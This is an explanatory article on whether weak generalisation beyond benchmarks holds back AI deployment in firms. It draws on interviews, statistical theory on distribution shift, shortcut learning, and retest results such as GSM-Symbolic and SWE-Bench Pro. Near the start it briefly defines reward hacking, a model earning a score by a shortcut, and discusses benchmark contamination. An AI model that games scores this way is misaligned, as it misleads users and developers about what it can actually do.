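# Generalisation beyond benchmarks as a bottleneck to deploying AI across industries

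## The claim and the terms needed to test it

In artificial intelligence (AI), generalisation means performing well on cases that differ from the ones developers used to train or tune a system. AI models often do better on published tests than in a firm's daily work. Many researchers and practitioners attribute this to weak generalisation, which they call the main obstacle to using AI across industries. Others blame the firms, their data and software, or the way developers measure performance.

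In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever said that AI models did very well on tests that looked hard, but that their economic impact seemed "dramatically behind". Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI and co-founder of the company Safe Superintelligence, gave an example from programming. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model fixes it but introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first. Sutskever was not sure how a system that passes difficult tests could get caught in such a loop.

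### How training could produce the gap

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers to improve the program's outputs. Language models are trained in two main stages. In pre-training, they learn to predict text, using as much of it as the developer can gather. In reinforcement learning, they then try tasks, and the training software adjusts them towards the attempts that score well. In the simple version Sutskever described, the model may take thousands of steps before it offers a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that single score becomes the training signal for every step that led to it. The tasks take place in an environment, which is a simulated workspace, such as a mock website or a set of spreadsheets, with a scoring rule attached.

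Sutskever offered two explanations for the puzzle. The first, which he called more whimsical, was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded, so they miss basic things. The second was that developers choose training that helps on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. Pre-training left them little to decide because they wanted all the data, but reinforcement learning requires them to choose from an endless variety of possible environments. They also want good scores on release day, so they build environments that would help on the benchmarks, probably without meaning to game anything. If the models also generalise poorly, they would score well but do disappointing work. Patel remarked that the real "reward hacking" (the field's term for earning a score by a shortcut) was then being done by the researchers.

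This is informed conjecture. Sutskever introduced his account of other companies' environment teams with "from what I hear", and he gave no figures.

Sutskever illustrated the idea with two students of competitive programming, in which people race to solve set puzzles by writing code. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the proof techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Patel guessed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem and then generate variations to train on as well. The analogy shows how a skill can be real but narrow, though it does not isolate training as the cause. A student who does that well after 100 hours was probably more able to begin with.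 When Patel asked what that student had before practising, Sutskever could only call it the "it" factor.

Patel saw two possible remedies. Developers could train models in a wider range of environments, covering good judgement about a large codebase as well as contest puzzles. Or they could look for a way for a model to get better at one thing by training on another. A wider range of environments would help a firm whose tasks no developer has thought of simulating only if breadth itself makes skills transfer.

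Sutskever thought the shortfall was fundamental and that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain part of that, since it gave people good vision and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and robustly, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so he concluded that people may have a better way of learning. Some readers took the interview to mean that making models larger no longer improved them. The Decoder reported in *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) that he corrected this within days, saying that scaling up current methods would continue to bring improvements but "something important" would still be missing.

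### Patel's argument from local tasks

A week after the interview, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, turned the puzzle into an argument about jobs. A supply chain of companies had emerged to build environments that teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. People do not have to practise in advance with every piece of software they might need. Patel reasoned that building in these skills beforehand would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, so the developers' spending suggests that they expect models to keep learning poorly. That inference is fairly weak, because a developer might pay for Excel training to meet customer demand this year, whatever it expects of models three years from now.

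His argument from what jobs involve is stronger. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her recent work included looking at microscope slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed what makes human workers valuable. Laboratories prepare slides differently, so a developer would have to build one training pipeline for this laboratory's macrophages, another for its next small task, and so on, which would take more work than it saved. A human assistant learns the same thing from a few corrections. He reckoned that a working day contains a hundred things that need judgement and local context, and that these vary between people and from day to day, so no predefined set of skills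 could automate even one whole job.

Patel considered the objection that teaching a skill once, centrally, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it again at every firm. He accepted this for browsers and other common tools but not for skills specific to one company. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argued that training in enough varied environments might give models general practical skills, much as pre-training gave them common sense. A model could then be put to work in an unfamiliar office, keep notes, and learn as it went. If so, the slides would need no training pipeline, only a model that reads the laboratory's instructions and remembers its corrections. Experiments can help answer the disputed question of whether broad training enables a model to learn a local task from context.

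Patel has since shortened his forecasts. In December 2025 he thought that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. By 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He changed his mind because of progress in areas where answers can be checked. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours, and he argued that AI research has similarly checkable measures of success. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still held that models are less productive because they lack certain learning abilities. GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, he said, but "it can't be my video editor". His argument about local tasks therefore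 still applies to current models, but he now expects it to stop applying much sooner than he did in 2025.

### Three claims in one

To call weak generalisation the main bottleneck is to make three claims at once, and a reader may accept one without the next.

The least contentious part of the claim is that there is a deployment gap, which is the difference between a model's benchmark score and its success rate in real use, whatever the cause. Measuring it requires both figures for the same model at about the same date. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and found that systems with strong benchmark scores often failed to be reliably useful. These cases establish that the gap occurs, but not how common or large it is.

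A further claim is that generalisation failure, where a model's skill does not carry over to new conditions, causes much of the gap. For example, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) hypothesises that training in simplified simulations teaches habits that work only there. Evidence for the claim has to come from comparisons that change only the conditions.

The strongest claim is that generalisation failure limits deployment more than anything else does. This claim concerns firms as well as models, so a laboratory experiment alone cannot settle it.

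### Breaking down the gap

Suppose a firm wants an agent to process supplier invoices. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools. Here it opens the email, reads the invoice, looks up the order and prepares the payment. It needs a scaffold (also called a harness), the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In this invented example, the agent scores 85% on a public benchmark of invoice tasks, 75% on fresh items of the same kind, and 55% on the firm's own invoices. In daily use, staff accept 40% of its output. The deployment gap is 45 points, made up of drops of 10, 20 and 15.

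The drop from 85% to 75% may be due to contamination, meaning that the training data included the benchmark's items or close copies of them. In that case the model answered partly from memory and the 85% overstated its skill, so the fault lies in the measurement. Evaluators guard against this with held-out tests, which are tasks kept out of the training data. If the developer instead drilled the model on tasks in the benchmark's style, as Sutskever suspects, the skill is real but does not carry over even to closely related tasks, which is a generalisation failure. The drop could also be due to chance. With 100 items in each set, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 5.6 points, so a 10-point drop is within the two standard errors that statisticians usually allow for chance.

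The most likely cause of the drop from 75% to 55% is distribution shift, a difference between the mix of cases that developers trained or tested a model on and the mix it handles in use. Distribution shift can lower a score even when the model's skill on each kind of case stays the same. Suppose the agent gets 90% of routine invoices right and 40% of awkward ones, such as those with part deliveries or disputed amounts. If 70% of the fresh test items are routine, the score is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75%. But the firm already has an older system that clears most of the routine invoices, so only 30% of those that reach the agent are routine. That change of mix alone lowers the score to 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40 = 55%.

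Whether that counts as a generalisation failure depends on why the agent does badly on awkward invoices. If experienced clerks from other firms handle them well, the clerks' skill has carried over and the agent's has not. If the clerks get them wrong just as often, the invoices are hard, and the benchmark contained too few of them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that benchmarks tend to under-represent hard cases in this way, because high scores increasingly reflect the easy and middling items, which least resemble the novel and ambiguous tasks of real firms.

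The agent may also lack information. For example, one supplier's invoices may always go to a particular manager, though nobody has written this down. Even a skilled new clerk would get that wrong until somebody explained it. Missing information can be a large factor. *FDE-Gym* (2026) varied only the instructions to the agents and found that the leading models' main difficulty was discovering unstated constraints. A failure is harder to classify if the agent could have asked but did not, because knowing when to ask is itself a skill.

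If the fall from 55% to 40% is measured on the same invoices, staff are turning down at least 15 correct outputs in every 100, and the agent's errors cannot explain that. Checking an invoice might take as long as processing it, or the result might arrive in the wrong system. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) traces shortfalls to causes like these, including how agents fit into people's work and the cost of integrating them. Poor reliability, meaning inconsistent success when the agent repeats the same task, could also make staff wary of correct outputs. Generalisation failure is a possible cause only if daily use brings new kinds of invoice, for example after a change in the tax rules.

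Assuming no new kinds of invoice, the four scores are consistent with generalisation failure explaining as many as 30 of the 45 points lost, or none of them. In the interpretation most favourable to the claim, it explains the first two drops in full. In the least favourable, contamination, missing information and staff preferences explain all 45 points.

### What would make it the main bottleneck

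The main bottleneck is the constraint whose removal would increase deployment most. Generalisation failure could account for a large share of the gap without being the main bottleneck. In another invented example, a firm has 100 possible uses for AI, and 10 of them are running. Another 30 need only models that cope better with unfamiliar cases, 20 need only changes in the organisation, and 40 need both. Fixing generalisation failure alone would raise the number running from 10 to 40, while fixing the organisation alone would raise it to 30, so generalisation is the main bottleneck. Managers would be right to name the model as an obstacle in 70 of the uses, but fixing it alone would allow only 30 of those to run.

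The rival explanation is that firms get little from AI because they have not connected it to their older software, put their data in order, trained their staff or redesigned the work around it. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) states outright that the organisation holds deployment back more than the model does, and *Position* (2026) draws the same conclusion more cautiously from surveys of firms.

Patel dismissed the idea that firms are just slow to adopt new technology as "cope". He borrowed a reply from the writer Steven Byrnes that skilled immigrants fit into an economy straight away, so a system with human abilities should too. The system should even find it easier, because it could read a firm's files in minutes, and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself instead of taking a risk on a new hire. This is a good argument that the models of 2025 were not equivalent to capable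 new colleagues. It is weaker evidence of what they lacked, because a human recruit gets a login, a manager and legal responsibility for the work in the first week, and an agent may get none of them.

*The Deployment Wall* argues that the choice of model is unlikely to decide whether a project succeeds, because the best and fifth-best models differ by fractions of a point on most public evaluations. This is a reasonable account of why one firm does better than another with similar models. But a weakness shared by all the leading models would hold every firm back, and comparing firms would not reveal it.

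## Theory: what a test score guarantees when conditions change

A firm that chooses a model for its benchmark score is relying on that score to predict how the model will do on the firm's own cases. Statistical theory justifies this when the test items and the firm's cases come from the same source, but it guarantees very little when the sources differ, unless further assumptions are made.

### The guarantee for an unchanged source

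Suppose an evaluator picks test items at random from a large source, such as all the invoices a firm received last year, and records the share that a model gets right. The firm wants to know the true accuracy, which is the share the model would get right across the whole source. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality that limits how far apart the two figures are likely to be. *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) applies it to classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories. For n independent test items:

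P(|test accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The left-hand side is the probability that the test score misses the true accuracy by at least ε. For 95% confidence, the evaluator sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for the margin, which gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). For 1,000 items, the margin is √(3.69 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points either way. If a model scores 85% on such a test, its true accuracy lies between 80.7% and 89.3% unless the evaluator drew a misleading sample, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

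Halving the margin of error takes four times as many test items. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) calculates that 185 items are enough for a margin of 10 points at 95% confidence, and 26,492 are enough for a margin of 1 point at 99% confidence.

*No Free Delivery Service* (2024) points out that the result holds for any model, training method and training data. A buyer can therefore use it without knowing how the developer built the model, but does need to know how the evaluator ran the test.

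For the guarantee to apply, the developer must have fixed the model without any contact with the test items. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns that the guarantee does not automatically hold when the same sample is used to fit and test a model. Contamination spoils a score for the same reason. Using one test for many models also weakens the guarantee. If each of 20 models has a 5% chance of a misleading score, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one score misleads is 64%. An evaluator can allow for this by widening the margin for 1,000 items from 4.3 to 5.8 points, but only if the developers chose all 20 models without seeing earlier results. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, says that once developers use one model's score to design the next, the test set is no longer a true test set in the strictest sense.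 The chapter adds that worst-case analyses of this problem may be too pessimistic. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists this gradual overfitting among the standard criticisms of benchmarks.

The items must also be independent, and business records often are not. Suppose the 1,000 invoices come from only 20 suppliers, each with its own layout, and the agent gets either all of a supplier's invoices right or all of them wrong. The test then contains only about 20 independent results, so the margin is 30 points instead of 4.3.

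### When the source changes

None of this carries over to data from a different source. *No Free Delivery Service* stresses that the test items must come from the true target distribution, and that nobody can guarantee they do. The *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme case in which the pictures stay the same but all the labels flip, so that every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. A previously perfect classifier would score zero, and nothing in the pictures would reveal the change.

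Milder changes also leave accuracy very uncertain. Suppose a model gets 90% right on the test source, and a firm's cases match that source except for 20% of a kind the test never included. The model might get all of those right or none of them, so its accuracy at the firm could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. A million test items from the old source would shrink Hoeffding's margin to 0.14 points but would not narrow this 20-point range.

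Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, calls distribution shift one of the most common problems in deploying models. Statisticians sort shifts by what changes and what stays the same. Below, x is the input, such as a photograph of a part, and y is the correct answer, such as "faulty".

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input does not. The textbook describes a company that trained a roadside detector for its self-driving car partly on images from a video-game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture.

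In label shift, the share of cases with each correct answer changes, but cases with the same answer look as they did before. Course notes from the University of Pennsylvania write the source distribution as p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y) and let only p(y) change. This happens in a factory when a supplier repairs a worn machine and a smaller share of parts are faulty, but the faulty parts look the same.

In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. If a car maker tightens its paint standard, a scratch that passed inspection last month is a defect this month.

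Covariate shift is usually cheaper for a firm to repair than concept shift. To correct covariate shift, a developer can retrain the model with more weight on the kinds of old examples that are more common in the new source. Estimating the weights requires new inputs but no new labels. The method fails for kinds of input that never occurred in the old source, because there are no old examples to reweight. Concept shift usually requires people to label cases again under the new rule.

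### A defect detector with unchanged skill

Label shift can make a useful performance measure much worse even when the model's skill stays the same. For example, a hypothetical detector flags 95% of faulty parts (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of good ones (its specificity). Its developer tests it on 10,000 parts, half of them faulty. A factory then runs it on 10,000 parts, of which 1% are faulty.

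| | Developer's test | Production line |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty parts | 5,000 | 100 |
| Faulty parts flagged | 4,750 | 95 |
| Good parts | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Good parts flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Flags that are correct (precision) | 95% | 16% |
| All decisions that are correct (accuracy) | 95% | 95% |

On the production line, 590 parts get a flag and only 95 of them are faulty, so precision is 95 / 590, or about 16%. In general, if π is the share of faulty parts,

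precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

To bring precision back to 95% at the factory, the developer would have to raise specificity to about 99.95%, or one false alarm per 2,000 good parts. Inspectors may well stop trusting the detector if they find that five in six flags are wrong. But it is still useful, because it narrows a search through 10,000 parts to 590 and misses only 5 faulty ones.

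If the firm judges the detector by its precision, this is a deployment gap without any generalisation failure. The factory can work out the new fault rate, π, without inspecting any parts. If the detector flags a share f of all parts, then π = (f − 0.05) / 0.90, so a flag rate of 5.9% gives a fault rate of 1%. This estimate is correct only if sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, and checking that takes labelled parts from the production line.

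### A bound on error in a new domain

For shifts in general, the best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their opening example is a spam filter that a developer trains on existing users' email and then gives to a new user, whose email is different. For yes-or-no classification, leaving aside a correction for sampling, they proved that

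error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + ½ × divergence + λ

The first term is the error rate on cases like those in the original test.

The second term measures how far apart the two domains are relative to a particular class of classifiers. Half the divergence is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often a pair disagrees in the old domain and how often it disagrees in the new one. A change that no classifier in the class can detect adds nothing to the divergence.

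The third term, λ, is the lowest combined error, old domain plus new, that any single classifier can achieve. If the car maker's new paint standard contradicts the old one, no single classifier can satisfy both, and λ is large. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that in such a case one cannot hope to find a good classifier by training on the old domain alone.

With an old error of 5%, a half-divergence of 20 points and a λ of 4%, the error in the new domain is at most 29%. The actual error might still be 5%, because the bound is only an upper limit.

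A firm can seldom calculate even the upper limit on error in the new domain. The first term, error in the old domain, is the easy one, because the theorem covers every classifier in the class, however it was trained, and a benchmark can serve as the old domain. Computing the divergence between the domains exactly means finding the best possible classifier for telling old cases from new ones, which is computationally intractable for most reasonable classes. Ben-David and colleagues approximate the divergence by training an ordinary classifier to tell the cases apart. The more easily it separates them, the larger the estimated divergence.

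The sampling correction is another obstacle. It depends on the number of unlabelled cases from each domain and on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For a simple class with a VC dimension of 10 and 1,000 cases from each domain, the correction at 95% confidence is 158 percentage points, which puts the ceiling above 100% error, so it excludes no possible error rate. With 100,000 cases from each domain, the correction is still 20 points. It grows with the VC dimension, which is far higher for large neural networks.

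λ is the most awkward of all, because its definition includes error in the new domain. Estimating it takes labelled cases from the firm. But a firm with 185 randomly chosen labelled cases can skip the theorem and measure the model's error directly, to within 10 points.

The theorem is more useful for showing how much those labelled cases help. Ben-David and colleagues also studied training on a mixture, with a weight α on the new domain's examples and 1 − α on the old ones. The penalty for the difference between domains shrinks in proportion to 1 − α, so putting half the weight on new examples halves it. But a small new sample is noisy, so relying on it heavily can increase the error. They showed that the best weighting always gives a bound at least as tight as using either source alone, which supports collecting some local examples even when a firm can get only a few.

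### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

The bound applies to every classifier in a class, but a shift harms some classifiers more than others. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. The data only partly determine how the model behaves, and the rest depends on arbitrary choices made during training.

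One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the daily transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only that difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 and a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. Yet at the peak, the first has about 30% of the population infected at once and the second less than 5%.

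The same thing happens in neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. On the usual test, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The lower average is an ordinary effect of covariate shift, but the wider spread is due to underspecification. A copy's score on the usual test was almost no use for predicting its score on the pixelated photographs.

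They found a similar pattern in a model intended for clinics that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies, identical except for the random starting point of the last stage of training, varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, so some extra variation was likely. Even allowing for that, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. BERT, an early language model, showed the same pattern. A hundred versions of it scored between 96.0% and 96.5% at working out whom a pronoun refers to, but differed widely in how much they relied on stereotypes about which jobs women do.

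These results weaken the argument in *The Deployment Wall* that the choice of model seldom decides whether a project succeeds. Two models can tie on a public test and still differ on a firm's own cases, and an updated version may not behave like the one it replaces. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a model under the specific conditions it will meet. Their better and worse copies scored alike on the ordinary test, so a developer who learned to pick the better ones might not lose any benchmark accuracy.

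### Shortcuts

Whether a copy of a model copes with new conditions often depends on which feature it relies on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as those in the real world. In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy dropped to chance because the network had learned their positions instead of the shapes themselves.

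Nothing in the training data favoured shape over position. A rule that counted white pixels would have worked too, since the moons were smaller. People see shape as the obvious answer only because of what they already know about stars and moons. All three rules would get the same score on a test with the same layout, however many pictures it contained.

Real data are full of such coincidences. Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier can do well by detecting grass, but then miss a cow on a beach. One pneumonia detector detected signs of which hospital an X-ray came from, and did poorly on X-rays from hospitals it had not seen. The roadside detector's reliance on a single texture was also a shortcut. The textbook also describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but struggled to recruit healthy older men, so it used university students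 as the healthy group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet without detecting the disease.

A shortcut is a full generalisation failure, because the model never had the skill its score seemed to show. Shortcuts are hard to find using only the original data, so somebody has to guess which coincidence the model might be using and build a test where that coincidence no longer holds.

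### Adoption when reliability is uneven

A firm often has to decide whether to use a model before it knows which tasks the model handles badly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats this decision as an economic problem.

In his model, tasks lie along a line. The AI has the correct answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so its expected error is small near a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. He compares this to a bridge on pylons, with spans that alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who considers any average above 6 metres unsafe would accept the bridge based on the 5-metre average but reject it based on the 6.8-metre one.

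If a benchmark has one item per gap, users experience 1 + CV² times the error it measures, where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge, CV is 0.6, so the factor is 1.36, which is the ratio of 6.8 to 5. If the known points are scattered purely at random, CV is 1 and users experience twice the measured error.

Gans then lets a firm choose between using the AI for every task and not using it at all. λ is now the density of known points, and average error is 1/(3λ). The firm should adopt the AI if this error is at most q, the error it can tolerate, which is small when mistakes are costly or hard to check. Until density reaches 1/(3q), improvements to the model are worth nothing to the firm because it is not using the model.

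However, a firm that can see how reliable the AI is on each task can hand over only the safe ones and benefit at any density. At the threshold, where using the AI for every task brings no net benefit, Gans's formulas imply that an informed firm would hand over about 60% of its tasks and gain about a third of what an error-free AI would be worth. So a firm with a disappointing pilot should find out where the errors fall before it gives up. It could sort results by type of task, send doubtful cases to staff, or ask its supplier to fix the worst gaps instead of raising average performance. This is an important qualification to the claim that generalisation is the bottleneck. Uneven skill creates the problem in Gans's model, but a firm with better information can gain much of the value before the AI's skill improves.

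Making the model larger improves the average more than it reduces unevenness. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Surprising failures become smaller, but only in proportion to the average.

The paper is pure theory, and the factor of two depends on its assumptions. It assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, but a real firm's tasks may cluster where the AI is strong, since common tasks tend to have plenty of training data. In that case, a benchmark of deliberately hard problems could understate how well the AI does at work. The paper also assumes that the informed firm knows the AI's reliability perfectly and at no cost. Gans accepts that in practice users have to learn it from experience, which is slow when tasks vary in many ways.

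### Where the theory stops

Guarantees that must cover every possible case are often much more pessimistic than actual results. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* gives a standard formula for the upper limit on the gap between a classifier's error on its training data and its true error. For a simple linear classifier with nine inputs and 1,000 training examples, that limit is 73 percentage points at 95% confidence. *Dive into Deep Learning* reports that guarantees of this type could require trillions of examples for deep networks, which typically generalise well from thousands. Larger networks often generalise better, although the formulas predict the reverse. The lack of a guarantee for a firm's cases is therefore not evidence that a model will fail on them.

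Very broad training raises a different difficulty, because the theory of shift measures how far new cases are from a known source. Moving from photographs to cartoons is a shift for a classifier trained only on photographs, but not for one trained on both. A firm's invoices might be new to a language model because its training data included none from these suppliers, or familiar because the data included millions of other invoices. We can't use the bound of Ben-David and colleagues to decide which description is right, because someone has to choose the source before calculating the bound.

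Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that larger datasets do not remove shortcuts, because even they contain systematic coincidences. D'Amour and colleagues found partial support for this when they repeated their image tests on a larger classifier pretrained on JFT-300M, a far bigger image collection. Its average accuracy was 55.5% on heavily pixelated pictures, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50, and 46.2% on pictures with distorted contrast, compared with 9.1%. But accuracy on the contrast test still varied by nearly 2 points across 30 copies of the larger model, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test. The comparison changed the size of the model along with the data, so it does not isolate the effect of broader data, and image classifiers from 2020 are weak evidence about the language models of 2026.

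These results also do not cover a system that learns on the job. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a fixed model, and an agent that keeps notes on a firm's corrections changes as it works. Its score on the first hundred invoices is not an estimate of its accuracy on the next thousand. The agent may improve with each correction, or it may write down a wrong rule and apply it to every later invoice.

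## Retests: how scores move when only the questions change

Theory can put a limit on how far a score will fall on new cases, but a firm also needs to know how far scores usually fall, which retests measure. In a retest, an evaluator keeps the kind of task and the scoring rule, replaces the items, and runs the same models again. In the invoice example, replacing the items lowered the score from 85% to 75%.

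Evaluators get new test items in three ways. Some write fresh items by following the original instructions, which avoids contamination but may accidentally make the test harder. Others alter old items, for example by changing the numbers in a sum. This hardly affects the difficulty, so a drop in scores suggests that the models had partly memorised the originals or relied on their wording. Others keep items private from the start. Private items stay useful for longer, but outsiders cannot check them, and they often come from different sources than the public ones.

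### Rebuilt image tests

In the best-known retest, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They followed the original procedures closely, yet accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models barely changed, and the gaps between them were wider on the new tests than on the old ones.

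The later models lost the least accuracy, which counts against the idea that years of reusing the same test had made its scores misleading. Researchers had more opportunity to adapt those models to the old pictures, so reuse should have made them lose the most. The drop more likely happened because the new pictures were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues concluded that classifiers "still do not generalize reliably" even under conditions this favourable.

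Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same regularity in other data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data, and the points tended to fall close to a single line. This held across models with different designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. The points fell closer to the line than existing theory would predict, and the line gives a more precise forecast than Ben-David and colleagues' upper limit.

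Researchers use the line to define effective robustness, which is how much better a model does on new data than its score on the old data would predict:

effective robustness = accuracy on new data − L(accuracy on old data)

Here L is the line through the results of ordinary models. Suppose that, in percentages, L(x) = 1.2x − 30. An ordinary model that scores 80% on the old test should score 66% on the new one. If a developer improves it to 85% and 72%, the model has become more useful, but its effective robustness is still zero because its scores are still on the line. Another model that scores 80% on the old test and 70% on the new one has an effective robustness of 4 points.

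A firm could apply this by testing several models on a sample of its own cases, fitting a line between their public scores and their scores on that sample, and using the line to predict how the next model will do. The prediction won't always be reliable, because Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial distortions of pictures and for a set of tissue images. Their finding is consistent with the differences D'Amour and colleagues found between copies of ResNet-50.

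Models that score better on familiar data can even do worse on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this. Shortcuts can add to the problem. Company records often contain both wrong labels and irrelevant fields, so a firm should check that models with better familiar scores also do better on its own cases before relying on those scores.

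### Altered school mathematics problems

For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates in which they could change the names and numbers. Every model scored lower on average on the new versions, with drops ranging from 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4o, one of the strongest, to 9.2. Since a pupil who can solve such a problem can usually solve it with other numbers, the larger drops suggest that weaker models partly depended on having seen the originals.

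The researchers then added a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, such as a remark that some of the fruit in a counting problem was smaller than average. Accuracy fell by up to 65.7 points. Even o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest model, which reasons at length before answering, lost 17.5 points. The models had trouble deciding which information mattered. Memorising the original questions cannot explain the drops, because the models did much better when only the names and numbers changed.

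These results describe models from 2024. By Patel's account, AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, so current models are unlikely to fail a school exercise because its numbers changed. That is an inference from much harder mathematics, not a repeat of the experiment, and it is weaker evidence about how models handle irrelevant information, which is common in office documents. The original questions are also now too easy to separate the best models. GPT-4o already scored 95% in 2024, and Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* reports that up to 5% of GSM8K questions are faulty.

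### Public and private code

Software offers the most useful current comparison. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, introduced *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a benchmark of 1,865 programming tasks. In each task, an agent must fix a bug or add a feature in a real codebase. It succeeds if the tests that failed before its change now pass and the tests that already passed still do. On average, the reference solutions change 107 lines across four files.

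Scale divided SWE-Bench Pro's tasks into three parts. The 731 public tasks come from 11 open-source projects. Another 858, which Scale keeps private, come from 12 other open-source projects, and the remaining 276 come from the proprietary code of 18 startups. According to Scale Labs' official results page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, the open-source projects use licences such as the GPL, which place conditions on reusing the code. Scale expects this to discourage AI developers from training on that code, whereas the startup tasks are hard to memorise only because they are secret.

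Morph, a company that sells coding tools, recorded the scores on the public and startup tasks on 14 September 2026. Scale had run four models on both with the same scaffold:

| Model | Public tasks | Startup tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
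| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 7.1 |

The margins in the last column combine Scale's 95% margins for the two scores. The average drop is about 10 points, and every model except Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by more than chance would normally produce. The lists had no scores for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

The true margins are probably wider, because the calculation assumes the tasks are independent. The tasks come from only 29 codebases, and Scale Labs found that every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in some codebases, while some models solved more than half in others. A few startups with difficult codebases could account for much of the drop.

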